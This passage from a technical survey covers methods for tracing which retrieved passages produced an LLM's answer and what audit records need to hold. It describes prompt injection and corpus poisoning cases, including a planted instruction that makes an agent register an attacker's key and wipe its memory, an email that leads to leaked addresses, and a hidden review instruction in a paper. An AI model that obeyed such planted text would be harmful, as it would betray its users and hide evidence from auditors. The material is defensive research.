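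An outsider could apply Khan and Bhuyan's test to a commercial model that accepts supplied documents, because the test needs only the text of the answers. The operator would have to run the test on an assistant that searches the live web, since outsiders can't normally change the pages the model receives. In both cases, the tester would also need to measure how often citations change when nothing has been planted, because commercial models often give different answers to the same prompt.

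## Finding a short set of passages that reproduces the answer

The opposite of a removal test is to give the model only a few of the passages and check whether it still gives the same answer. If it does, those passages form a sufficient set that is short enough for a person to read.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a method that searches for a short set of passages that reproduces the model's answer. The researchers work with journalists who are extracting names and events from more than 1.5 million pages of police records on the use of force. One document can run to 35 pages, and a reporter checking an officer's name that a model found may have to review all of them. BLIP needs only the text of the model's answers, so an outsider could use it on a commercial model that accepts supplied documents.

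### Sufficient, minimal and strictly minimal sets

Let T be the full text, Q the question and L(T, Q) the model's answer. For a selection P of sentences from T, kept in their original order, Lin and colleagues' definitions amount to the following:

- P is sufficient if L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q).
- P is minimal if it is sufficient and removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.
- P is strictly minimal if it is sufficient and no smaller selection from P is sufficient.

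An invented example shows how a minimal set differs from a strictly minimal one. A text reads, "The limit is 90 days. A later act cut it to 60 days. Parliament then reversed that change." Given all three sentences, a model answers 90 days. Without the first sentence, the text no longer contains the 90-day figure, and without the third, the answer becomes 60. Without the second, "that change" seems to refer to the 90-day limit, so the model may say that the limit no longer applies. The three sentences are therefore a minimal set, but not a strictly minimal one, because the first sentence alone also produces "90 days".

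*Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) uses similar definitions for software repair, where a set of code is sufficient if the model can use it to write a fix that passes the tests. According to the paper, a problem generally has more than one sufficient set, since either of two helper functions may be enough. Finding the smallest set would require trying every possible selection, so both methods look for a minimal set instead.

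### How BLIP searches

The obvious way to find a minimal set is to delete one sentence at a time and keep each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours and over 100 times the cost of the original answer. BLIP first discards most of the text in large pieces:

1. Split the text into 20 blocks of equal size and rank them by how closely they match the question and answer.
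2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until it repeats the answer.
3. If about eight blocks are not enough, switch to a binary search, which halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking each time.
4. Go through the remaining sentences from last to first, deleting each one that the answer does not need. If more than about ten sentences remain, try deleting one, then two, then four at a time, and go back to one after a failure.
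5. Repeat step 4 until a complete pass deletes nothing.

Adding blocks one at a time requires processing less text than a binary search when the evidence ranks near the top. If the top three blocks are enough, the model processes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 blocks, compared with at least 19 for a binary search. Working from last to first also saves money, because consecutive prompts then begin with the same text and the model can reuse its stored computation. At the prices Lin and colleagues used, reused text cost half as much as new text with GPT-4o mini and a quarter as much with Gemini 2 Flash.

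Step 5 guarantees a minimal set, but it guarantees a strictly minimal one only if the task meets a further condition. Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if a sufficient set always stays sufficient when text is added. They call a task weakly monotonic if every sufficient set can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time and stay sufficient at each step.

The strong condition makes every minimal set strictly minimal. The paper offers a proof that the weak condition does too, but the proof assumes that the minimal set is one of the growing sets, which the definition doesn't require. Suppose a text has four sentences and the model repeats its answer only when given sentence 1; 1 and 4; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 2 and 3; or all four. This task is weakly monotonic, and sentences 1, 2 and 3 are a minimal set, but the set isn't strictly minimal because sentence 1 alone is enough.

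The reported frequencies are also based on a looser standard than the definitions. Across three models and three datasets, the paper describes 81% to 98% of tasks as strongly monotonic. These figures are the average share of randomly enlarged sets that still gave the answer. A task in which 95 of 100 enlarged sets gave the answer therefore counts as 95% in the average, although it is not strongly monotonic. These flaws matter little for an audit, because the set still reproduces the answer even though it may contain more sentences than necessary.

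### Two minimal sets for the 90-day claim

In the benefits example, suppose that the model has not learned the rule in training. The answers in the table are invented.

| Passages given to the model | Figure in the answer | Status of the set |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | 90 days | Full context |
| A and B | 90 days | Sufficient but not minimal |
| A, the regulation | 90 days | Minimal |
| B, the withdrawn leaflet | 90 days | Minimal |
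| C, D and E | 30 days | Not sufficient |

A search that returns one set will return the regulation or the leaflet for reasons unrelated to which one the model used. If it deletes passages from last to first, it removes E, D, C and B, and returns A. If the leaflet had come before the regulation, the same procedure would have returned the leaflet. BLIP's ranking could also put the leaflet first, because "You have 90 days to claim" closely resembles the question and answer. The search would then stop at the leaflet without testing the regulation.

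An extension of BLIP searches for several minimal sets. It splits the text in half, scores how well each half reproduces the answer, and continues with the more promising half. Here it would find the 90-day answer in A, B and C but not in D and E, and further splitting would produce A and B as separate sets. Raising the number of sets from one to five increased the computation from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that needed to generate the original answer. The extension can miss a set that needs a passage from each half if either half also contains a sufficient set.

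An auditor can check for missing sets by deleting every passage in the sets already found and asking the model the same question again. If the answer changes and the task is strongly monotonic, any other sufficient set must include at least one of the deleted passages.

The list of minimal sets also distinguishes two cases that Shapley values and ContextCite score alike. When either passage is enough, A and B are each a minimal set, and when the model needs both, the only minimal set contains both. The list also shows the department that the leaflet alone can still produce "90 days" if the regulation drops out of the search results. It doesn't show whether the model originally used the regulation, the leaflet or both.

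### Cost and size on seven datasets

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on 500 question-document pairs from each of five datasets. The table gives results for their recommended search with GPT-4o mini. Cost is relative to answering the question once from the full text.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share of text in the minimal set | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper, scientific papers | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
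| Natural Questions, Wikipedia pages | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia extracts | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| CUAD, contracts | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| PubMedQA, medical abstracts | 891 | about 12% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The search is fast enough for an operator to run whenever someone questions an answer. The reported times leave out the ranking of the blocks, which the researchers did beforehand. On the first three datasets, stopping after the first phase would have taken only 0.2 to 0.35 times as long as generating the original answer, but it would have left 11% to 20% of the text to read.

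For comparison, the researchers asked three models to name the sentences that contributed to each answer. The named sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases with GPT-4o mini, 74% with GPT-4o and 53% with Gemini 2 Flash. Retrieving the most similar 10% of the text did so in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. BLIP's sets always succeeded because BLIP rejects any set that fails this test. The failures of the named sentences add to the evidence that a model's account of its sources is unreliable, although some of those sentences may have supported the answer but lacked context that the model needed.

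The other two datasets contain tables of about 64,000 tokens, with 100 questions each and a known set of rows behind every answer. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions, depending on the table and the difficulty. Models asked to name the rows did so for 58% to 83%. This is good evidence that BLIP finds the right data when only one set of rows can justify the answer, but the 90-day claim has two sets of passages that can each justify it.

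### What the guarantee covers

BLIP guarantees that the same model gives an equivalent answer from the shorter text. Another language model is usually used to judge whether the answers are equivalent. Lin and colleagues tested five such judges on 2,000 labelled pairs of texts, and their accuracy ranged from 90% to 97%, averaging about 94%. Because BLIP uses the judge after each deletion, a single wrong judgment can make it remove a sentence that the answer needs. The researchers measured BLIP's 100% success rate with the same kind of judge, so that rate can't reveal these mistakes. For the 90-day claim, an auditor can avoid the judge by checking whether the new answer contains the same number of days.

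The answer can also vary from run to run. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token each time and ran each of 500 prompts from three datasets 50 times. On average, 93% to 99% of the runs for a prompt gave the most common wording, and 97% to 99.8% gave the most common meaning. BLIP handles near-ties by accepting any answer whose probability is within 0.01 of the highest. This tolerance is adequate for models that always choose the most probable token. Many assistants choose tokens partly at random, so the original answer may not be the most probable one. An auditor would have to run each set of passages several times and report how often it reproduced the answer.

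Lin and colleagues write that BLIP reverse-engineers how the model reached its answer, but their tests don't establish this. A model that reads the regulation alone may do something different from what it did with all five passages. Lin and colleagues also judge a set by whether it would lead a person to the same answer, which tests whether the set supports the answer. In one of their examples, the question is when a scientific paper was published. The text around the title gives the year, but so does an unrelated entry in the list of references, and either one reproduces the answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to tell them apart.

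Calculations cause similar problems. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a model could reproduce that answer from the number 3 alone. Lin and colleagues therefore advise against relying on minimal sets for averages or for questions about what a document does not contain.

They also exclude wrong answers, arguing that no set of passages can correctly justify one. But a sufficient set may be most useful to an investigator when the answer is wrong. If the assistant had wrongly told someone that they had 30 days, and passage C alone reproduced that answer, the investigator would have strong reason to suspect passage C.

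The paper doesn't discuss answers that the model can give without the passages. If the model gives 90 days with no passages, the empty set is sufficient and is the only strictly minimal set. BLIP's second phase would delete every sentence and return nothing, which shows that the model didn't need the passages but gives a reader no evidence to check. An instruction to answer only from the passages could make matters worse. The model might refuse to answer without any text but recall the figure when given passage D, and BLIP could then return D even though D gives no deadline.

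Yes-or-no questions have a related weakness, because a model may answer "yes" on very little evidence. They make up 71% of the CUAD questions and 41% of the PubMedQA questions, so some of the short sets found on these datasets may explain little.

A minimal set also leaves out any text that qualifies or contradicts the answer if the assistant would give the same answer without it. The assistant answers "90 days" with or without passage D, the exception for late claims, so D appears in neither minimal set. Someone who read only the regulation would correctly conclude that the claim has support, but might tell a person on day 95 that it was too late to apply.

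### From an answer to its separate claims

An answer with several claims needs a larger set of passages, and a reader who doubts only one claim would have to read the evidence for all of them. A more precise check splits the answer into claims, finds spans for each, and tests whether the spans support the claim. Splitting is hard because a claim often depends on the words around it. If the assistant writes, "This benefit has a strict deadline. You must claim it within 90 days", the second sentence does not name the benefit. Taken alone, it would wrongly make Passage C and any other passage about deadlines seem relevant.

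*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which the reader highlights words in the output and the system finds the source words that support them. A language model first rewrites the highlighted words as a sentence that makes sense on its own. For example, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating." The system then searches the source for matching spans, either by prompting a language model or by comparing the model's internal states for the source and output.

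In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) recover the missing context from grammar instead. In one example, a company earned "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". If the reader selects "one", the method finds the verb "earned" and collects the words that belong to the same fact, including "2012" but not "2013". It then combines these words' attention weights to find the source. The method chose the right passage more often than GPT-4 and earlier methods that use internal signals.

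Hirsch and colleagues tested LAQuer on summaries of several documents and on long answers to questions. They had GPT-4o split the outputs into facts to simulate what readers might highlight. They then used an entailment program to check whether the chosen text supported each rewritten fact, and checked a small sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of facts found to be supported in each check. In two rows, the model used Attribute First, a method that selects source spans before writing.

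| Text offered as evidence | Summaries, program | Summaries, people | Answers, program | Answers, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source documents | 84.5 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 90.9 |
| LAQuer's spans from all documents | 49.7 | 39.0 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Attribute First's spans | 58.0 | 54.3 | 83.9 | 53.6 |
| LAQuer's spans from within those | 42.4 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 50.2 |

For the long answers, LAQuer cut the evidence to read from about 4,600 words to 38, not counting common words such as "the". But when people checked the shorter text, they found that it failed to support four in ten of the facts. It often left out the broader subject, such as which court a list of issues concerned.

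The table also shows how much an automatic support check can mislead. Hirsch and colleagues describe the human results as following similar trends, but that is true only for the summaries. For the long answers, the program scored Attribute First's spans 13 points higher than the full documents, while people scored them 37 points lower. The program probably missed evidence in long texts and accepted short spans that lacked necessary context. The human sample had only 20 examples for each combination of task and method, but the 30-point gap between the program's and people's scores for Attribute First is too large to ignore. An auditor who uses such a program should have people check a sample of its results, including some where it found support.

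### Using influential passages to check an answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite can help a model recognise its own mistakes. They reasoned that an answer is less likely to be right if the passages that influenced it don't support it. The experiment used Llama-3-8B and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

1. The model answers from the full context.
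2. ContextCite scores the sentences, using 256 removals.
3. The model combines the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. The model reads only the highest-scoring sentences, or the documents that contain them, and judges whether the statement follows.
5. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the score for the answer.

The researchers measured how often this score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. It did so substantially more often than the score the model gave after checking its answer against the whole context. This is a practical benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that it came from finding influential sentences in particular. The only comparison was with the full context, and a model may also check better with any short selection of relevant text. Sentences chosen by similarity to the answer would have been a useful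 control.

In a second experiment, the model answered again from only the highest-scoring sentences. The quality of its answers improved on both datasets, so some of the answers must have changed. Influential passages are therefore not always sufficient to reproduce the original answer, and an auditor who needs them to be has to test whether the model gives the same answer from those passages alone.

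The check can also reject correct answers and accept outdated ones. If the model recalled the 90-day limit and the highest-scoring passages contain no deadline, a correct claim would fail the check. An answer based on the outdated leaflet would pass, and an auditor would need a record of which documents are in force to catch the error.

### Whether highlighted evidence helps people

Chatbots rarely give users anything they can check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges with real assistants. Of the qualifying responses, 31.9% contained language attributing information to a source, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Experiments on whether evidence improves people's judgement have given mixed results.

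Lin and colleagues asked eight people to rate the evidence for answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. BLIP's sets of passages averaged 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for ordinary search results. The raters judged that BLIP's sets had the right amount of information 82% of the time, and that the search results did 21% of the time. These ratings don't measure whether people caught more errors, and a minimal set that leaves out an exception might also be rated highly.

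Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, directly measured how well twelve people judged whether answers were correct according to a text. The people saw highlights from a model trained to find supporting sentences, highlights from a model of the same size without that training, or no highlights.

| Highlights | Average time per answer | Correct judgements |
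|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| From the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlights reduced the time people took by about 14%. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but a study of 12 people is too small to establish a gain of that size. Poor highlights lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, which would be a serious concern if a bigger study confirmed it. People may have trusted the highlights and skipped the sentence that mattered.

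Links that look accurate can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark facts in a question and the matching facts in their answers, then showed people the result with coloured highlights. The average time to check an answer fell from 62 to 47 seconds, and people recognised correct answers more accurately. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights made them more likely to believe it. A set of passages that has been tested and found sufficient to reproduce the answer might have a different effect, because the models in this study marked the source facts themselves and took them from the question, not from retrieved passages.

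In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people read a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Even irrelevant citations, which the researchers had chosen at random, increased people's trust in the answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Other results are more favourable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. The form in which people receive evidence may affect their effort more than their accuracy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people given the full document, the most relevant passages, or help from a language model. Those with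 the full document reported a higher workload, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Ranking the evidence can save reading without hiding any of it. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) puts enough information to settle a claim as early as possible in a list and keeps the remaining evidence below it. In its user study, this reduced reading and improved verification compared with showing only a selection. For the 90-day claim, the list could start with the regulation, followed by the exception for late claims and then the leaflet, marked as withdrawn. The reader could confirm the figure from the first entry and still see the exception.

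## Tracing text planted to mislead the model

Many investigations start from an answer that somebody already knows is wrong. In 2024, when asked about cheese not sticking to pizza, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to the sauce. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) attribute the advice to a Reddit joke in the model's context. A fact check would show that the answer is false, but the operator has to find the joke to stop it from misleading the next person.

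Attackers plant text to mislead language models. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents that present a falsehood as evidence, such as a fake leaflet with a false 180-day deadline for claims. In prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in a document, web page or email, and the model follows it as though it came from the user.

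An agent can turn one planted instruction into a series of actions, and the auditor may notice only the last. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. A planted instruction on the download page leads the agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory, while carrying on with the user's task. An auditor who investigated only the cleared memory would miss the key, which the attacker could still use.

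### Why planted text can be easier to trace

A false answer chosen by an attacker usually comes only from the planted text, whereas an ordinary claim may draw on several passages and on the model's prior knowledge. In one set of TracLLM tests, the model never gave the attacker's answer without the planted instructions. Without the planted false documents, it gave that answer in only 5% to 17% of cases. A successful injection also tends to have one strong effect, because it overrides the other passages.

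Researchers can measure accuracy directly in these tests because they plant the text and know where it is. ContextCite estimates influence by removing random parts of the context. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests, it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Qian and colleagues describe an assistant that read an email containing a planted instruction and sent private address data to an outsider. Their method scored the instruction far higher than the rest of the email.

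A method that traces planted text with high accuracy may do worse on ordinary claims. It may easily find an instruction that overrides everything else in the context, but be unable to tell whether "90 days" came from a regulation or a leaflet.

### TracLLM: searching groups of passages

TracLLM saves time by discarding most of the context in large groups:

1. Split the context into passages, for example of 100 words, and divide the passages into a few groups.
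2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores.
4. Split each of these in half, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is a single passage.

Searching a context of 200 passages takes six rounds, with at most ten groups in each. TracLLM runs the whole search three times, once each with Shapley values, leave-one-out and a single-text test, which gives the model only one group at a time. Each search produces a list of top passages with scores, and TracLLM then gives each passage its highest score from the three lists.

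TracLLM also changes how Shapley values are averaged. Suppose the answer is "Alice is taller than Charlie". The passage "Bob is taller than Charlie" helps the model only if "Alice is taller than Bob" is already present, so averaging over every order in which passages could be added dilutes its score. TracLLM instead averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions. This makes the passages responsible for the answer stand out, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are better for ranking passages than for measuring how much each one mattered.

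Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage if the model gives the answer exactly when at least one of those passages is present, or exactly when all of them are. The first condition matches the earlier case in which either passage A or B was enough, and the second matches the case in which the model needed both. The proof does not cover attacks that fit neither condition, and it also assumes exact Shapley values and a list long enough to hold every responsible passage.

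### AttnTrace: attention with subsampling

Several of the same researchers then developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which starts from averaged attention weights and corrects two weaknesses in that approach.

Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, so averaging over all the tokens weakens the signal. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

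The other weakness is that similar passages share attention, because a head's weights must add up to 1. If m tokens have similar raw scores, the largest weight that any of them can receive is limited:

largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the largest gap between the top raw score and any other. If five planted copies each contain one such token and their scores are identical, none can receive an attention weight above 0.2. AttnTrace therefore draws a random 40% of the passages, measures attention, and repeats this 30 times. On average, a sample contains two of the five copies, which raises the limit to 0.5.

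A passage's final score is its sum over the samples divided by 30, even though each passage appears in only about 12 of them. A passage that happened to be drawn 15 times would score 25% higher than an equally influential one drawn 12 times. This matters little if the planted text scores much higher than everything else, but it could change the order of two ordinary passages.

### Accuracy and running time

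The table shows results from the AttnTrace paper for Llama 3.1 8B. In the MuSiQue test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words. In the HotpotQA test, they added five false documents per question to the collection, and the system retrieved 50 passages. Every method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of those five that were planted, and recall is the share of all planted passages that the method named.

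| Method | Instructions: precision / recall | Seconds | False documents: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Single-text test | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
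| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out fails because deleting one copy leaves four others. Recall is lower than precision for instructions because some of them spanned more than one passage. There were then more than five planted passages, so a list of five could not include them all.

AttnTrace is clearly the best method in this table, but the test with five copies makes TracLLM look less useful than it is. Each copy could mislead the model by itself, so testing one passage at a time was as accurate as TracLLM on planted instructions and almost 100 times faster. TracLLM has an advantage when there are fewer copies. With a single planted instruction, it found 93% of the planted passages on average across three datasets, compared with 84% for testing one passage at a time. With a single false document, the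 figures were 92% and 78%.

AttnTrace's lead also depends on the model. With Qwen2 7B, AttnTrace was no more accurate than TracLLM on the MuSiQue instructions, though it was still about 19 times faster. On the false documents from HotpotQA, its precision was 0.99, compared with 0.89 for TracLLM.

Closed services don't reveal their attention weights, so Wang and colleagues had a proxy, Llama 3.1 8B, read the context and the closed model's answer, and ranked the passages by the proxy's attention weights. In tests with three planted instructions, this method found 87% to 92% of the planted passages for six closed models, including GPT-5. Removing the five highest-ranked passages cut the attacks' success rate from 38–82% to at most 3%. A proxy's scores normally show only what influenced the proxy, but this removal test shows that the passages also influenced the closed models.

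The researchers also tried AttnTrace on a scientific paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o mini strongly recommended accepting the paper. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first. The researchers don't report what the model wrote without the instruction. The model might have recommended acceptance anyway, so the case shows that AttnTrace can find the hidden text but not that the text changed the recommendation.

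### Locating the exact words

Finding the right passage can still leave an auditor with too much text. Suppose someone inserts the 27-character sentence "You have 180 days to claim." into a genuine page, and the passage that contains it has 900 characters. Marking the whole passage covers the planted sentence, but 97% of the marked text is genuine. Marking only "180 days" includes no genuine text but covers just 30% of the planted sentence.

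Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, present RAGCharacter, which searches for the smallest piece of text responsible for a wrong answer. It starts from the logged prompt and needs only the model's written output:

1. Find the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, mask those words and run the model again.
2. If the problem persists, mask up to five passages one at a time and choose the one whose absence most weakens the wrong answer.
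3. Test up to five sentences within that passage, then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. Cut the best candidate in half repeatedly, keeping a half that still suppresses the wrong answer when masked.

The researchers tested it with five kinds of poisoning attack and compared it with character-level versions of two earlier methods. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge passages, and RAGOrigin ranks passages by their responsibility for the answer. The scores in the table are averaged over four open models and shown as a range across the five attacks. F1 combines the share of planted characters that a method marked with the share of marked characters that were planted.

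| Method | Natural Questions: F1 | Innocent share of marked text | MS MARCO: F1 | Innocent share of marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0–13% | 0.77–0.95 | 0–18% |
| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 29–71% | 0.28–0.66 | 33–81% |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 18–71% | 0.38–0.70 | 31–69% |

RAGCharacter finds more of the planted text and wrongly flags less of the rest. But these scores are for a span that the program chooses by matching the wrong answer's wording, not the span it finds by masking text and rerunning the model. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may work better on attacks that state the false answer explicitly. An attack that led the model to infer the false answer would be a harder test.

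The results also cover only wrong answers that matched a planted one. In 29% to 48% of cases on MS MARCO, the researchers couldn't trace the Gemma model's answer to any planted text. The scores exclude these cases, but real investigations would include them. GPT-5 mini mostly declined to answer and repeated a planted answer in only 3% to 10% of cases across the two datasets.

### Several passages, repeated facts and informed attackers

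Testing passages one at a time works poorly when planted texts mislead the model only in combination. Wang and colleagues compared this method with TracLLM on pairs of texts that jointly misled GPT-4o mini. When the planted texts were instructions, one-at-a-time testing found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%. When they were false documents, the figures were 36% and 91%. AttnTrace later did at least as well as TracLLM, in 21 seconds or less.

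Recall fell when an attack used more planted passages. On three datasets, AttnTrace's list of five passages included 77% to 87% of the planted ones. A list of ten included 88% to 98%, but more than half of the passages on it had not been planted. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin found at most 37% of the planted passages. The attacks failed against the tested model under the normal prompt, so the researchers removed the user's instruction in order to study the tracing.

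An auditor can also repeat the search. In a TracLLM test with ten planted instructions, the researchers removed the five highest-ranked passages, checked whether the answer had changed, and ran the search again if it hadn't. This took an average of 2.1 runs and found 80% of the planted passages, with a precision of 0.93.

Planted text that repeats genuine material is harder to isolate. A fake page might copy the regulation word for word and change only the deadline. Tracing whole passages would then implicate a page that is almost entirely accurate, while a character-level search could identify the altered deadline. *ActGuard* (2026), a system for checking an agent's actions before they happen, merges passages with nearly the same meaning so that repetition doesn't lower their scores. This makes sense for an instruction planted several times, but in an audit it could merge the genuine regulation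 with the altered copy and hide the changed deadline.

Some attackers will know how the auditor traces text. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace against attackers with full access to the model, using one planted text for each of 50 questions. AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. This is encouraging, but each context had only ten genuine documents, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves. An attacker with more time or a different approach might be better at evading AttnTrace.

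Asking a model to name its own sources is much less secure. In the TracLLM experiments, GPT-4o identified 78% to 88% of the false documents that had led to an answer. When the researchers wrote the documents to interfere with citation as well, it identified only 37% to 55%.

### Finding a cause without assigning blame

An influential passage may be accurate and harmless. Passage C, for example, correctly states the rule for another benefit, but it would cause an error if the assistant misread it and wrongly told someone that they have 30 days. Deleting the passage would harm the people who need that rule. The withdrawn leaflet might also cause a wrong answer after the law changes, but whoever left it in the index would be responsible, not its author.

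Cui and Liu's own example shows how a search can identify the wrong text. A model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Two retrieved passages mention Sydney. One correctly says that it is the country's largest city but not its capital, and the other falsely says that it is the capital. If the accurate passage ranks higher, RAGCharacter tests it first, and if masking "Sydney" there changed the answer, the search would stop and report a true sentence as the misleading text.

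TracLLM and AttnTrace also return a fixed number of passages, whether or not anyone planted anything. When the context contains one planted instruction, about four of the five passages TracLLM returns were not planted. An auditor needs a separate check to decide which, if any, are malicious.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to select three passages and gave only those to DataSentinel, a program that detects planted instructions. This reduced the share of clean documents that DataSentinel wrongly flagged from 100%, when it read the whole text, to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type. Such a detector would still miss a false leaflet that contains no instruction.

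When auditing an agent, an auditor also has to consider what the user asked for. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), an agent's search results normally supply information for the user's task, but an injected instruction makes them a decisive cause of the agent's next action. *AgentSentry* (2026) adds that the same action can be a legitimate step in one case and the result of outside text in another. For example, sending an address to a courier is part of arranging a delivery the user requested, but it is a data leak if the agent does it only because of an instruction in an email.

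Yao and colleagues therefore compare each of an agent's actions with what the user's request authorised. They check the type of action, its target and any limits the user set, then trace unauthorised actions back to the text that introduced them. To test the system, they mixed records of successful attacks with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. In 94.2% of cases, the system identified the step at which the planted text entered, and 93.6% of the steps it assigned to attacks were part of those attacks.

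Their system links the steps by reading the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what influenced the agent. Before attributing an unauthorised action to a web page, an auditor should therefore rerun the agent without the suspected text and check whether it still takes the action.

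## What an audit record must hold and which errors it can bear

An auditor who wants to rerun a model without a suspected passage needs a record of everything the model received the first time. A list of retrieved pages is rarely enough. Suppose the benefits assistant wrote "You must claim within 90 days [1]" in March, the department removed the old leaflet from the index in April, and a claimant disputes the answer in November. By then, the pages may have changed, the provider may have replaced the model, and it may be impossible to tell which passage was number 1.

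### What to store for each claim

| What to store | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The question and all earlier messages | Whether the user had already mentioned 90 days |
| The exact text of each passage as the model received it, with the document's version and legal status that day | Whether a length limit cut off the deadline, and whether the leaflet was already out of force |
| The order and labels of the passages | Whether a later test presents them in the same way |
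| The developer's instructions, tool requests and tool results | Whether another part of the context supplied the figure |
| The model's exact version and any identifier that the provider returns | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| The settings that the software sent, such as the temperature, which controls how far chance affects the choice of tokens | Whether the answer was the model's most probable one |
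| The full output, including any reasoning and failed attempts | Whether the model had already written the figure in a note |
| The binding between each citation and the exact record it names | Which document "[1]" meant |
| For each attribution score, the method, the question it answers, the number of runs, the raw results and the threshold | What the score means, and whether someone else can repeat it |

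Nguyen's Attribution Contract makes the question in the last row explicit. Faizan and Alharthi add that the record should explain how a measured score relates to the quantity it stands for. Their system measures changes in wording as a substitute for changes in probability, and a reader who doesn't know this could wrongly compare its scores with those of a method that measures probabilities directly.

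*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule. Suppose the department requires the assistant to cite only documents in force. If the log omits each document's status on the day it was cited, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the assistant complied, however many events it records.

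A field can also be present but wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 stored runs of agents working on invented financial tasks. The logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent one. When an agent's decisions varied between runs, the software had rewritten the logs and left the lists of tool results empty. An auditor who trusted those logs might conclude that the tools had returned nothing. Khatchadourian therefore recommends marking missing data differently from an empty result, and keeping each retry separate from the attempt before it.

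An operator can save space by storing each version of a passage once and having each answer's record refer to it. The reference must identify the version, or a record from March could lead to text that somebody edited in April. Storing only a hash, a short code computed from the text, is riskier. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches what the model received, but can't recover the passage from the hash if no copy survives.

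Anyone who can edit the record can remove inconvenient passages from it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, a log that accepts only additions, a log in which a chain of hashes exposes any later change, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can check. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing it to a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay too short to justify leaving records unprotected.

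A signature can't show that the record was complete when somebody signed it, because an operator could leave out the leaflet and sign the rest. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves each agent run as a folder of files, then signs and timestamps it. Its checking program can report that a record is intact but not trusted, which is useful to an auditor who doesn't know who signed it.

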